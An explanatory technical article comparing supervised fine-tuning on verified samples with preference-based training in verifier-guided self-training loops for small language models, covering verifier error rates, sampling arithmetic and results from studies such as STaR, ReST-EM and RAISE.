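# Verifier-Guided Fine-Tuning Loops for Small Language Models: Supervised versus Preference-Based Training

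## How a verifier-guided training loop works

A verifier-guided training loop improves a language model using the model's own output. In each round, the model writes several answers to each problem in a set, a checking procedure called a verifier scores the answers, and a training program adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The next round starts with the adjusted model. The verifier can be a script that compares a final number with an answer key, a set of unit tests, a circuit simulator, or another language model.

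The loop is appealing mostly because it produces training data from inexpensive checks, such as running a test suite or comparing two numbers. Worked solutions to hard problems are expensive, and for many narrow tasks nobody has written any. The loop suits small language models, here meaning those with roughly 0.1 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), because one or two graphics processors can often handle both the sampling and the retraining.

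After the verifier scores the answers, the developer has to decide what to do with the ones that failed. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains only on the answers that passed. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs, each with one passing and one failing answer to the same problem. Much of the debate about these loops concerns this choice, but its effect depends on the rest of the loop.

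### One round, step by step

Suppose a developer has 5,000 algebra problems with known answers and a 4-billion-parameter model that answers about a third of them correctly. One round of the training loop works as follows.

1. Choose the prompts. The developer holds back 500 problems for testing and trains on the rest.
2. Sample. The current model writes N answers to each training prompt, with enough randomness that the answers differ.
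3. Score. The verifier marks every answer, in the simplest case 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.
4. Select. A script removes duplicates and picks the training data: passing answers for SFT, or pairs of a pass and a fail for DPO.
5. Retrain. The training program updates the model on the selected data.
6. Evaluate. The new model answers the 500 held-back problems, which played no part in training.
7. Repeat from step 2 with the new model, until the held-out score stops rising.

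In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training after pretraining, Lambert (2026) describes nearly the same sequence for the version that ends in SFT and calls it rejection sampling. He says that prominent projects use it constantly but hardly anyone documents the details. Most of the settings below therefore rest on convention and trial runs.

The results repeatedly use two measures, pass rate and pass@k. A prompt's pass rate is the share of the model's sampled answers that the verifier accepts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. A model that solves a problem one time in ten has a pass@1 of 10% on that problem and a pass@8 of 57%. Training can raise pass@1 just by making the model more consistent on problems it could already solve occasionally, so pass@k at a large k is a better guide to whether the model can solve new problems.

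### Settings that change the outcome

The loop needs variety among the samples. The temperature setting controls this variety by changing how randomly the model chooses each word. At zero, the model always takes its most likely continuation, so all N answers are the same and the verifier has nothing to choose between. Lambert gives 0.7 to 1.0 as a common temperature range, with 10 to 30 or more answers per prompt, and warns that too few answers make the training biased or noisy.

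The selection method affects how evenly the training examples cover the prompts. Lambert gives an example with five prompts and four scored answers to each. Taking the best answer to each prompt gives five training examples. Taking the five highest scores overall also gives five, but two of them answer the third prompt and none answers the fifth, whose best answer scored only 0.6. A pass/fail verifier creates a similar imbalance, since an easy prompt may yield eight near-identical passes and a hard one a single pass. Developers remove duplicates and cap the number of answers they keep per prompt so that easy prompts do not dominate the training set.

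A new round can continue from the previous round's weights or retrain the original model on all the data gathered so far. Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, continued from the previous weights in their multi-round experiments with Google's open Gemma 3 models. Continuing takes less compute and keeps what the model learned in earlier rounds, including any habits it picked up from the verifier's mistakes. Restarting limits the buildup of those habits, but all of the improvement must then come from the accumulated data.

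The developer also chooses how much of the model to change. Full fine-tuning updates every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to selected layers. A variant, QLoRA, saves more memory by storing the frozen weights at 4-bit precision. King and Koutavas (2026) note in *Learning from Mutants* that QLoRA can fine-tune a 65-billion-parameter model on a single 48-gigabyte graphics card, which means models a tenth of that size can be fine-tuned on consumer hardware. The trained matrices fit in a small file, so one base model can serve several tasks with a different set of matrices for each.

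As a control, Lambert suggests training a second copy of the model on the same number of answers picked at random. If the model trained on verified answers does no better than this copy, the verifier has contributed nothing, however much the score rose. Scores can easily rise without the verifier's help, because fine-tuning a model on its own answers also teaches it to put the final answer in the expected format. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that the accuracy of models with 7 and 14 billion parameters rose after one round by more than the filtering could account for, and that the extra gain came from better formatting.

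### Three ways to retrain

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) in a target answer, given the tokens before it. When the targets are the model's own passing answers, this is called verified SFT or rejection-sampling fine-tuning. Failing answers don't directly affect the weights.

DPO takes a prompt with a chosen and a rejected answer and widens the gap between their log-probabilities, relative to a reference model. The reference is a frozen copy of the model being trained, usually saved at the start of the round. Failed answers therefore directly affect the weight updates, as examples of what to make less likely.

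Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method that samples a group of answers to one prompt, compares each answer's score with the group's average, and makes above-average answers more likely and below-average ones less likely. It then samples again from the updated model, so generation and training alternate in much shorter steps than in a loop of SFT or DPO rounds.

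An on-policy sample comes from the model as it currently is, not from an earlier version or another model. Lambert notes that people who work with preference data use the term more loosely, for answers from the same family of models. In a round of SFT or DPO, the samples are on-policy when training begins and become less so as the weights change.

KL divergence measures how far the trained model's output distribution has moved from the starting model's, and it is zero when the two are identical. Many recipes penalise it to keep the model from losing its general abilities while it trains on a narrow score.

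### What eight samples yield

The choice between SFT and DPO affects which prompts contribute to training. This example assumes N = 8 independent samples per prompt and a verifier that makes no mistakes. If a prompt's pass rate is p, all eight answers fail with probability (1 − p)⁸ and all eight pass with probability p⁸. SFT can use the prompt if at least one answer passes, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − p)⁸. DPO also needs at least one answer that fails, so the probability that it can use the prompt is 1 − (1 − p)⁸ − p⁸.

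| Pass rate of the prompt | Chance of at least one SFT target | Chance of at least one DPO pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 57% | 57% |
| 0.5 | 99.6% | 99.2% |
| 0.95 | about 100% | 34% |

SFT and DPO both get nothing from hard prompts where no sample passes the verifier. On easy prompts, SFT keeps collecting targets, but about two thirds of the prompts at a pass rate of 0.95 yield no DPO pair because every sample passes. This difference grows as the loop succeeds and pass rates rise. The DPO training set shrinks towards problems the model still sometimes gets wrong, while the SFT set fills up with problems it has nearly mastered. Without a cap on targets per prompt, a prompt at 0.95 supplies 7.6 SFT targets on average, compared with 0.8 from a prompt at 0.1.

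This may or may not favour DPO. The model learns little from easy prompts, but they may help it retain existing skills. Drawing more samples also raises the chance of getting a pair. With N = 30, that chance is 96% at a pass rate of 0.1 and 79% at 0.95.

Like DPO, GRPO with pass/fail scores needs both passing and failing answers to the same prompt. Gupta and Joshi (2026) note in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier error, that a group of answers with identical rewards produces no learning signal, and that such groups are common even when the verifier is correct.

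### Kinds of verifier and how they err

Real verifiers sometimes accept wrong answers (false positives) or reject right ones (false negatives). Gupta and Joshi conclude that which error is more common depends mainly on what a verifier checks and who built it.

Answer checkers extract the final answer and compare it with a reference. Most of their errors are rejections of correct answers. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three widely used rule-based checkers for mathematics. More than 99% of the answers they accepted were right, but on average they recognised only 86% of the right answers. A rule may fail to match equivalent answers, such as "3 hours" and "180 minutes". The checkers recognised a smaller share of right answers when stronger models produced them. *TinyV* (2025) traces most such rejections to ordinary words in the model's answer or in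 the reference.

A verifier's configuration can greatly affect which correct answers it accepts. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote reference answers in ways that provably preserve their meaning and ran them through four checkers. The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same inputs, and two configurations of the same software library disagreed on 49.9% of the cases. For one common configuration, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures on inputs it was supposed to handle. A developer has to examine the rejected answers to find such errors, but can then fix them in an afternoon.

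Unit tests run a program on sample inputs and tend to err by accepting code that is wrong in a case nobody tested. Gupta and Joshi report that the original tests of MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, accept 15.3% of the programs that a larger test suite rejects, although inspection showed that only about half of those programs were wrong. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) used the same exercises to train a 1.5-billion-parameter code model and stresses that drawing more samples does not average out these errors, because the tests accept the same wrong program every time. Tests written by a language model can instead reject correct code. In one audit in the survey, 61.9% of such tests were defective and rejected the known correct repair.

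Formal verifiers check a mathematical proof line by line, or prove that a program meets its specification. Their logic is about as reliable as software gets, but the weak point is the statement being checked. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, audited five collections of theorems for Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Their automatic checks raised 4,833 findings, 398 of them mechanically certified, including theorems with contradictory premises that can be proved without doing the intended mathematics. Lean had checked every proof correctly, but the formal statement sometimes did not match the problem its author had in mind.

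Trained scorers, which are models trained to score answers numerically, do not all err in the same direction. One 7-billion-parameter scorer in the Gupta and Joshi survey accepted only 2% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. Language models used as judges, which read an answer and give a verdict, more often err towards accepting answers. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, one judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. A rule-based checker on the same problems accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones.

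Those error rates do the most damage on hard prompts. Take 100 answers to a problem with a true success rate of 10%. The judge accepts about 8 of the 10 right answers and about 30 of the 90 wrong ones, so only 22% of the accepted answers are right. At a success rate of 95%, the same judge produces a set that is 98% right. This calculation holds the error rates fixed, which probably overstates the judge's accuracy. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, tested 14 open models and GPT-4o as judges without access to reference answers. They found that judges recognise right answers less often on hard problems and miss more errors when a stronger model wrote the answer. A judge that was adequate in the first round may therefore be inadequate by the fourth, though Gupta and Joshi point out that nobody has measured this directly during reinforcement learning.

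### Why checking can be enough

Even that poor verifier helps, because filtering raises the share of correct answers from 10% to 22%. Filtering raises this share whenever the verifier accepts correct answers at a higher rate than wrong ones. If retraining then brings the model close to the quality of the filtered set, the model improves without anyone supplying a worked solution.

When the verifier is an answer key or a compiler, the extra information comes from outside the model. Self-checking is a harder case, because it helps only if checking answers is easier for the model than producing them. Song and colleagues measured this with the generation-verification gap, which is the average quality of a model's answers after weighting or filtering them by the verifier's scores, minus the average before. They also defined a relative version that divides the gain on each prompt by the room left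 for improvement, because a model that is already 99% right can gain at most one percentage point.

Their 2024 measurements cover base models, without later instruction training, from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. For each prompt they sampled 128 answers and had a model score each answer once. The smallest models, including Qwen-2 with 0.5 billion parameters, showed no positive gap on mathematics under nearly all checking methods, even though they solved a fair number of problems. With the more stable checking methods, the relative gap grew steadily with pretraining compute.

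The task mattered as much as size. On trivia questions, the gap stayed below one point for every Qwen-2 model up to 72 billion parameters, presumably because a model that doesn't know a fact can't check it either. On 4-by-4 Sudoku, where checking should be far easier than solving, the 7-billion-parameter model had no gap. The 72-billion-parameter model solved 8.8% of puzzles, and filtering its answers by its own judgments added 17 points. With repeated rounds, the gap disappeared within two or three, and pass@k fell at large k, so the model's answers became less varied as it became more accurate.

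Later work has complicated the trend with size. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) measured a similar quantity, the share of accepted answers that are right minus the solver's accuracy, in 37 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Newer reasoning models gained very little from checking their own answers, probably because they already check them while solving. Qwen3 models used phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of their outputs, compared with 1 to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Verifiers from a different model family helped most, apparently because models tend to accept reasoning that resembles their own. These results suggest that developers who have to use a language model as the verifier will do better with one from a different family than the solver.

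Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) also partly challenge the trivia result in *The Future of Facts*. They taught invented facts to models of 3 to 14 billion parameters and tracked how well the models could state and confirm them. In every model family, the ability to confirm facts came before the ability to state them, but this gap usually closed with more exposure. The two findings conflict less than they seem to because the tests differed. Davidson and colleagues mainly asked models to judge candidate answers supplied from outside, while the trivia test had models judge answers they had just produced. A model that has reasoned its way to a wrong answer is bad at recognizing that it is wrong. The trivia test is also closer to how a training loop works.

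Results are more encouraging for frontier mathematics. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three strong models check their own solutions to open-ended problems step by step. On nearly all problems, they judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. This comparison is a little generous because a checker that accepts every step would match the writing score exactly, so only the margin above that score is evidence of checking ability.

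Training results for small models agree with the 2024 measurements. Qi and colleagues let Gemma 3 models judge their own answers to logic puzzles and trained them with DPO on the resulting pairs. The 1-billion-parameter model barely improved, from 7.8% to 8.4%. The 4-billion-parameter model went from 31.0% to 40.7%, and reached 46.6% when a true answer checker built the pairs instead. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), which trains models on writing tasks by comparing pairs of answers against written criteria, also reports larger gains for larger models. Its trained models beat their untrained versions in 54.6% of comparisons at 0.6 billion parameters, where 50% would be a draw, and in 75.2% at 14 billion. A model of a billion parameters or less is a weak judge of its own work, so a developer at that scale will usually need an external checker.

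### Why people train small models this way

Narrow technical tasks often have such a checker, and the practical case for small models is strongest there. Users can run a small model on their own machines without sending confidential material to an outside company, and no supplier can withdraw it. King and Koutavas note, for example, that early research on their problem can no longer be reproduced because it used GPT-4, which OpenAI removed from its programming interface in 2026.

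One study fine-tuned a small Gemma 4 model to write and repair loop invariants, the statements a program verifier needs in order to reason about a loop. To create failed examples, the researchers deliberately broke correct invariants and used the Dafny verifier to confirm that the broken versions failed. After training, the model got 50.8% of 472 test programs through the verifier on its first attempt, up from 8.1%. This is only half of a verifier-guided loop, because the failures didn't come from the model's own attempts, but it shows how much a reliable checker can help a model that could barely do the task before.

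A fuller example is *SLIC* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which trained a model of 4 billion parameters to adjust component sizes in amplifier circuits. The model proposes changes, a simulator measures the result, and the model tries again, for up to eight turns. The simulator is the verifier, and a design passes if it meets its targets for gain, power use, bandwidth and stability within a 5% tolerance. Training began with SFT on filtered attempts by a much larger model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and continued with GRPO on the small model's own attempts.

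The untrained model succeeded on 2.3% of the tasks within eight turns. SFT raised this to 26.5% and GRPO to 87.1%, close to the 90.6% of OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra, after about 39 hours of training on two B200 graphics processors. The SFT data came from another model that succeeded on only 38.6% of the tasks, so GRPO's larger gain does not show that SFT is the weaker method. On six circuit types held out of training, the small model reached 70.6%, compared with 86.2% for GPT-6-Astra, so part of its near-parity was specific to the designs it had trained on.

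Confidentiality was one of the main reasons for using a small model. Chip manufacturers' process data is secret, and most commercial settings forbid sending it to a hosted model. Other reasons were lower running costs and the prospect of several specialised models working side by side on different parts of a chip. When the team moved the trained model to a commercial TSMC manufacturing process without further training, it succeeded on 55.8% of tasks with familiar circuit types, about 29 percentage points more than the version trained only with SFT.

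## The case for training only on verified successes

A developer who has sampled and scored a batch of answers could delete the failures and train on the rest. People who favour verified SFT think this is usually the right choice, and that anything more complicated needs to justify its added complexity. Part of their case is convenience. SFT needs no rejected answers and no reference model, so it can use prompts where every sample passed and takes less memory than DPO. *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues, 2023) describes its version of the loop as simple and stable, with few settings to tune, and notes that a developer can check the filtered data for signs of verifier exploitation before training on it.

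Training only on successes is stable because SFT's objective has an upper limit. SFT maximises the log-probability of the target answers, which can't exceed zero, so there is little left to gain once the model is nearly certain to give those answers. Pushing down a failed answer has no such limit, because its log-probability falls towards minus infinity as its probability approaches zero. An optimiser can keep suppressing a failure long after the model has stopped producing it, and damage other outputs in the process. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) makes this argument and treats deleting the failures as the simple way to avoid a collapse. DPO's loss flattens as the gap between the two answers widens, which reduces the problem but doesn't limit how far the rejected answer's log-probability can fall. SFT also lowers the probability of other answers, since probabilities must sum to one,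 but it doesn't target any particular answer.

### From STaR to ReST-EM

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the loop to reasoning in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. The model wrote out its reasoning and an answer for each training question, and a script kept the reasoning that led to the right answer. When the model failed, the researchers put the correct answer into the prompt as a hint, let the model try again, and removed the hint before training. In each round, they retrained the original model on the newly collected data.

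The trained model scored 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option multiple-choice questions. The same model scored 60.0% after fine-tuning on the answers without reasoning, and a fine-tuned GPT-3, about 30 times larger, scored 73.0%. The loop reached only 10.7% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, compared with 5.8% for fine-tuning on answers alone. The loop also needs a model that can already solve some of the problems, and GPT-2 was too weak to start even on addition.

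In *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) named a single round of this kind rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT). They first fine-tuned LLaMA models on the human solutions in GSM8K, then sampled 100 solutions per question and discarded those with a wrong answer or a miscalculated step. Of the rest, they kept one solution for each distinct list of equations, then retrained the base model on these and the human solutions.

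| Model | Accuracy after SFT on human solutions | Accuracy after RFT | Distinct correct solutions per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 35.9% | 41.7% | 5.25 |
| Llama 2 7B | 41.6% | 47.5% | 5.19 |
| LLaMA 13B | 43.0% | 49.1% | 5.26 |
| Llama 2 13B | 50.0% | 54.8% | 5.29 |
| LLaMA 33B | 54.6% | 54.5% | 2.78 |

The largest model gained nothing, although on average 88.7 of its 100 samples per question were correct. It had overfitted the training questions, and its samples were mostly repeats. The number of distinct correct solutions seems to matter more than the total. Pooling samples from several models supports this, as it raised LLaMA 7B to 49.3%.

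ReST, the method of Gulcehre and colleagues, replaced the answer key with a trained scorer and applied the loop to machine translation. After each round of sampling, the model trained several times on the same batch, each time keeping only samples above a higher score threshold. On a German–English test, the average score rose from 70.9 to 77.8 after one round of sampling and to 83.1 after two. Online reinforcement learning with PPO, a standard algorithm, reached 71.6 with about as much training data as one round of ReST. PPO also lost nearly 8 points on BLEU, a separate measure of translation quality, while ReST lost none. Plain SFT scored higher than the several more elaborate losses the team tried inside the loop. However, human raters preferred the translations from one round of sampling to those from two, even though the scorer rated the latter higher.

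*Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) returned to pass/fail verifiers with a method called ReST-EM. It sampled 32 solutions to each competition problem in the MATH collection and 64 to each programming problem in APPS, kept at most 10 passing solutions per problem, and retrained the base model each round. The models were versions of Google's PaLM 2, whose sizes Google has not published. On MATH, the smaller model gained 5.94 points and the larger one 6.34. Training on the model's own solutions beat training on human ones even with a single solution per question, so a shortage of worked solutions may not be much of a handicap for developers of small models.

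Yuan and colleagues found that gains shrink as models grow, while Singh and colleagues found the opposite. The results probably differ because the 33-billion-parameter model had little left to learn from GSM8K, while PaLM 2 still had much to learn from MATH. Both results are encouraging for models under 14 billion parameters on problems they sometimes solve.

The recipe is still in use. *CUA-Master* (2026) trains agents to operate computers. In every round, it fine-tunes the same base checkpoint on all the verified runs collected so far. It then switches to reinforcement learning because the gains from SFT level off.

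### The loop as expectation-maximisation

Singh and colleagues justify the loop as an instance of expectation-maximisation, a general method for maximising a probability that involves a sum too large to compute. For a given prompt, let p(y) be the model's probability of giving answer y. The pass rate P is the sum of p(y) over every answer the verifier would accept. The goal is to maximise the sum of log P over the training prompts.

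Nobody can list every acceptable answer, so the method works with a lower bound. Let q be any probability distribution that covers only passing answers. Jensen's inequality, which says that the log of an average is at least the average of the logs, then gives

log P ≥ Σ q(y) · log [p(y) / q(y)].

Each round improves the bound in two steps. The first step holds the model fixed at its old version, p₀, and chooses the best q. The two sides of the bound are equal when q(y) = p₀(y) / P₀ for passing answers, where P₀ is the old pass rate, and q(y) = 0 for failing ones. This q is the old model's distribution with the failures removed and the rest rescaled to sum to one. A developer can draw from it by sampling the old model and keeping the answers that pass.

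The second step holds q fixed and changes the model. The only part of the bound that depends on the model is Σ q(y) · log p(y), the average log-probability of the passing answers. SFT maximises this average. Since the bound equalled log P at the start of this step, raising the bound raises log P by at least as much. With enough samples and a successful optimisation, a round therefore can't lower the total log pass rate on the training prompts, as measured by the verifier. The guarantee doesn't cover held-out prompts or true correctness.

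Supporters of verified SFT also favor this target because q has the smallest KL divergence from the old model of any distribution that always passes. That divergence is −log P₀, which is about 0.9 at a pass rate of 40% and 4.6 at 1%. An exact fit would therefore change the model only as much as the verifier requires, and least on prompts it already handles well.

### What a second round can add

Suppose 30% of the programs a model writes for a coding prompt are correct, 10% are wrong but pass the tests, and the other 60% fail. The pass rate is 40%. If SFT on the passing programs fits its target exactly, all of the new model's programs pass the tests, but 75% are correct and 25% are wrong.

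A second round then changes nothing, because every sample passes the filter and the model trains on its own existing distribution. Verified SFT cannot distinguish between accepted answers, so the ratio of correct to wrongly accepted answers remains 3 to 1 in every later round, as it was before training, provided the verifier always gives the same verdict on the same program.

Real training falls short of an exact fit, so a second round can recover some of what the first missed. Any further gains have to come from other prompts. Training on one problem may improve the model on similar ones, so a prompt with no passes in the first round may have some in the second. In *STaR*, Zelikman and colleagues taught GPT-J to add numbers without using hints. The model generally stayed poor at sums of a given length until it was good at sums one digit shorter, which made the longer ones solvable. They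 also found that improvement ends when the model stops solving new training problems.

Singh and colleagues tested whether extra rounds help more than extra samples. One round on MATH with three times as many samples reached 40.3%, against 41% after two ordinary rounds and 41.9% after three. The difference is small and they could not repeat the runs, but it is consistent with the argument. On APPS, which has about a third as many problems, a second round made test results worse while training performance kept rising. With fewer prompts, a model can memorise solutions more easily and has less to learn that transfers to new problems.

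Finite sampling also makes the fixed point less exact than the algebra implies. A valid method that the model uses 5% of the time has a 66% chance of being absent from eight samples. When that happens, SFT trains only on the more common methods, and the rare one becomes rarer. This is one reason to remove duplicates and draw more samples than the pass rate alone requires.

### Filtered SFT as reinforcement learning

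Reinforcement learning on a pass/fail verifier usually optimises the average pass rate, not its logarithm. *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* (Qin and Springenberg, 2025) shows that filtered SFT maximises a lower bound on that objective too. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives a short version of the proof. Let u be the ratio of an answer's probability under the new model to its probability under the old one. The new model's pass rate equals the average over the old model's samples, counting each passing answer as u and each failing answer as zero. Because u ≥ 1 + log u for every positive u, replacing u with 1 + log u gives a lower bound. Training can change this bound only through the log-probability of the passing answers.

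When training begins, u is 1 for every answer, and the two sides have the same value and slope. SFT's first small step is therefore, on average, a true reinforcement learning step. The approximation gets worse as the model moves away from its old version. If an accepted answer falls to a tenth of its old probability, its contribution to the pass rate falls from 1 to 0.1, while its contribution to the bound falls from 1 to −1.3. SFT therefore pushes strongly to keep every stored answer likely, including answers the model no longer needs.

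Qin and Springenberg's remedy, importance-weighted SFT, multiplies each target's contribution by the ratio u. An accepted answer therefore counts for more if the new model is more likely than the old one to produce it, and for less if it is less likely. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), which tested the method as a baseline, limited the weights to between 0.2 and 1.8 so that no answer could dominate training. Because the weights depend on the old model's probabilities, this variant needs a reference model, which plain SFT does not.

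Importance weighting has brought modest gains in tests by others. In *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025), Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B trained on rejection-sampled mathematics data averaged 31.86 over five benchmarks with importance weighting and 30.28 with plain SFT. When the researchers trained on supplied solutions instead of filtered samples, importance weighting did worse than plain SFT on some benchmarks for Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters. The researchers had no stake in making importance weighting look good, since they were promoting a competing method that weights each token by the model's current probability of producing it, but a gain of 1.6 points is hardly enough to make plain SFT obsolete.

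A related criticism of SFT applies less to these loops. *GFT* (2026) describes SFT as reinforcement learning with a very sparse reward, given only for reproducing the expert's answer exactly and weighted by one over that answer's probability. An answer the model would almost never write therefore gets an enormous weight, which makes training erratic. In verified SFT, the targets are the model's own samples, so improbable answers rarely appear among them. At the start of each round, this rarity cancels the large weight.

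### SFT on verified access policies

*RAISE* (Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers, 2026) reports the strongest recent results for SFT on verified answers. The study trained models to translate written access rules into Cedar, a language for specifying who may do what in a software system. In one example, only finance managers may make payments, and only during business hours. The invoice also needs prior approval, unless the manager is on the company network. A model can easily write the network exception as a separate rule and omit the business-hours condition, producing valid Cedar that permits payments at midnight.

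The verifier is a symbolic solver that analyzes all possible requests at once. Each task has 7.65 checks on average. Some limit what the policy may allow, some specify requests it must allow, and some require that at least one legitimate request can succeed. A policy counts as a semantic success only if it is valid Cedar and passes every check. SFT used 4,386 tasks, reinforcement learning used 1,039, and testing used 375.

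Before training, Qwen3.5-9B succeeded on 2.67% of the test tasks, even with a prompt that explained Cedar's syntax. Three epochs of SFT with LoRA raised this to 42.93%. Without fine-tuning on Cedar, GPT-6 Astra scored 33.60% and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.67%. Part of Qwen's improvement came from learning the language, since the share of its policies that were valid rose from 45% to 99%. But the share of valid policies that were correct also rose, from 5.9% to 43.3%, so syntax can't account for all of the improvement.

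The team then tried six forms of reinforcement learning on top of SFT, each using different information from the verifier.

| Training after SFT | What it uses from the verifier | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 42.93% | 46.40% |
| Binary Reward GRPO | Pass or fail | 43.47% | 44.80% |
| Coverage Reward GRPO | Share of checks passed | 42.13% | 46.93% |
| Formal Dominance GRPO | Which checks passed | 43.73% | 43.47% |
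| Critique-GRPO | Descriptions of failed checks | 42.67% | 46.13% |
| SDPO | Descriptions of failed checks | 43.73% | 45.60% |
| RAISE-OC | Descriptions and counterexamples | 46.93% | 48.00% |

Five of the six methods added at most 0.8 points on either model. RAISE-OC added 4.0 points on the smaller model (15 more tasks out of 375). When all eight samples for a task fail, RAISE-OC adds a description of a failed check to the prompt, with an example request where one is available, and samples again. It then updates the model as if the new samples had come from the original prompt, with a correction for the difference. Tasks with no successful samples gave the other methods little training signal. Under ordinary GRPO, 38.57% of the 9-billion-parameter model's sample groups contained no success.

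None of the six is DPO. The nearest is Formal Dominance GRPO, which ranks one failed policy above another if the first passes every check the second passes and at least one more. It gained 0.8 points on the smaller model and lost 2.9 points on the larger one, but these results are weak evidence about training on pairs of one passing and one failing policy.

These results support SFT on verified targets more than they support the self-training loop. A pipeline built on GPT-5.5, rather than Qwen, generated each target policy and repaired it until it passed the checks. A self-training loop would have started far more slowly. At a 2.67% success rate, eight samples on each of the 4,386 SFT tasks would have yielded about 940 passing policies from some 35,000 attempts, many of them probably on the easiest tasks. The expectation-maximisation argument also doesn't apply, because the targets were not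 filtered samples from Qwen's own distribution.

All the results come from one training seed, so a difference of three tasks between methods could be chance. The same pipeline produced the training targets, the reward and the test checks, so the model may have learned how that pipeline resolves ambiguous rules. On CedarBench, an independently built set of 221 tasks, SFT still raised the 9-billion-parameter model from 0% to 39.37%. Ordinary GRPO added 3.17 points to that and RAISE-OC added 4.07, so reinforcement learning looks more useful on CedarBench than on the main test.

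A fourth SFT pass through the data changed nothing, and an extra SFT pass over the reinforcement learning tasks lowered success by 5.6 points. But GRPO without SFT left the smaller model at 0% success because the model never wrote a valid policy to reward. For a model that can barely do the task, training on verified examples from another source may be the only practical way to start.

### Discarded failures, easy prompts and lucky answers

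Critics of verified SFT object first that it discards most of the verifier's results. On a hard prompt, seven of eight samples may fail, and the model learns nothing directly from them. Supporters can reply that with a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, failed answers contribute nothing to the basic reinforcement learning update either. Subtracting the average reward makes failures contribute, but at the start of a round this changes only the noise in the update, not its average direction. The reply holds for the first step but is weaker afterwards, and noise matters a good deal when a prompt has only eight samples.

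A more practical reply is to turn failures into successes. *Re-ReST* (2024) has a second model revise an agent's poor attempts using feedback from the environment, and adds the corrected attempts to the SFT data. The *RAISE* experiments suggest how much this could yield. When Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers showed the fine-tuned 9-billion-parameter model its failed checks and let it revise its policy once, success rose from 42.93% to 64.00%, compared with 45.33% when they told it only that it had failed. They did not use the repaired policies for SFT, but a developer with an informative verifier could.

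Easy prompts are a second problem because they supply most of the passing answers. Keeping every passing answer weights each prompt by its pass rate, which suits the goal of raising the average pass rate. The logarithmic goal gives equal weight to every prompt with at least one passing answer. A cap on answers per prompt, such as the limit of 10 in ReST-EM, moves the training set closer to equal weighting.

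*Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) goes further and multiplies each target's weight by one minus the model's current success rate. Its derivation assumes that correct answers are supplied, but the same weight is easy to apply to filtered samples. With eight samples per prompt, this reduces the average contribution of a prompt with a 95% pass rate from 7.6 targets to 0.38, and that of a prompt with a 10% pass rate from 0.8 to 0.72. The harder prompt then counts for about twice as much as the easier one.

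Giving the model the answer as a hint can help with a prompt that has no passes, where a cap or a weight can't, but results are mixed. In *STaR*, hints raised CommonsenseQA accuracy from 68.8% to 72.5% but GSM8K accuracy only from 10.1% to 10.7%. A model that already has the answer can also state it without sound reasoning. Singh and colleagues dropped hints after early trials in which they led to many more solutions with a correct answer and faulty reasoning.

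Correct answers reached through bad reasoning also occur without hints, and they are probably the most serious objection. SFT trains the model to imitate the whole accepted solution, so a lucky guess teaches it the bad reasoning along with the right answer. Drawing more samples can make this worse. On a five-option question, a model that guesses at random has an 89% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. Zelikman and colleagues found that sampling at higher temperatures consistently produced worse models for this reason, and that on addition the written working eventually became meaningless. ReST-EM drew far more samples without a similar collapse, presumably because the answers to competition problems are hard to guess.

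Any loop whose verifier checks only the final answer has this problem, however it retrains the model. Checking more of the output reduces it, as Yuan and colleagues did when they rejected solutions with miscalculated steps. There is also some evidence that filtering by final answer improves reasoning on balance. In a small test on one set of commonsense questions, Zelikman and colleagues had 20 crowdworkers rank explanations for questions that GPT-J answered correctly both before and after training. The workers were 30% more likely to rank the trained model's explanation higher.

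Verified SFT can also make a model overconfident. *EpiCaR* (2026) reports that STaR, its main baseline, often improves accuracy but greatly worsens calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. The fixed point may explain this, because the training target puts all the probability on passing answers whether the old model passed 95% of the time or 5%, and the data doesn't record how often it failed.

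## The case for training on pairs of successes and failures

Supporters of preference training see the failed answers as some of the most useful data the loop produces. On any one problem, a model tends to make the same few mistakes, such as applying a discount to the wrong price, and each failed sample shows one of them. SFT can't use these samples because training on them as targets would lead the model to make more errors, as Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*. The loop has already generated and scored the failures, so a method that learns from them gets more out of the same compute.

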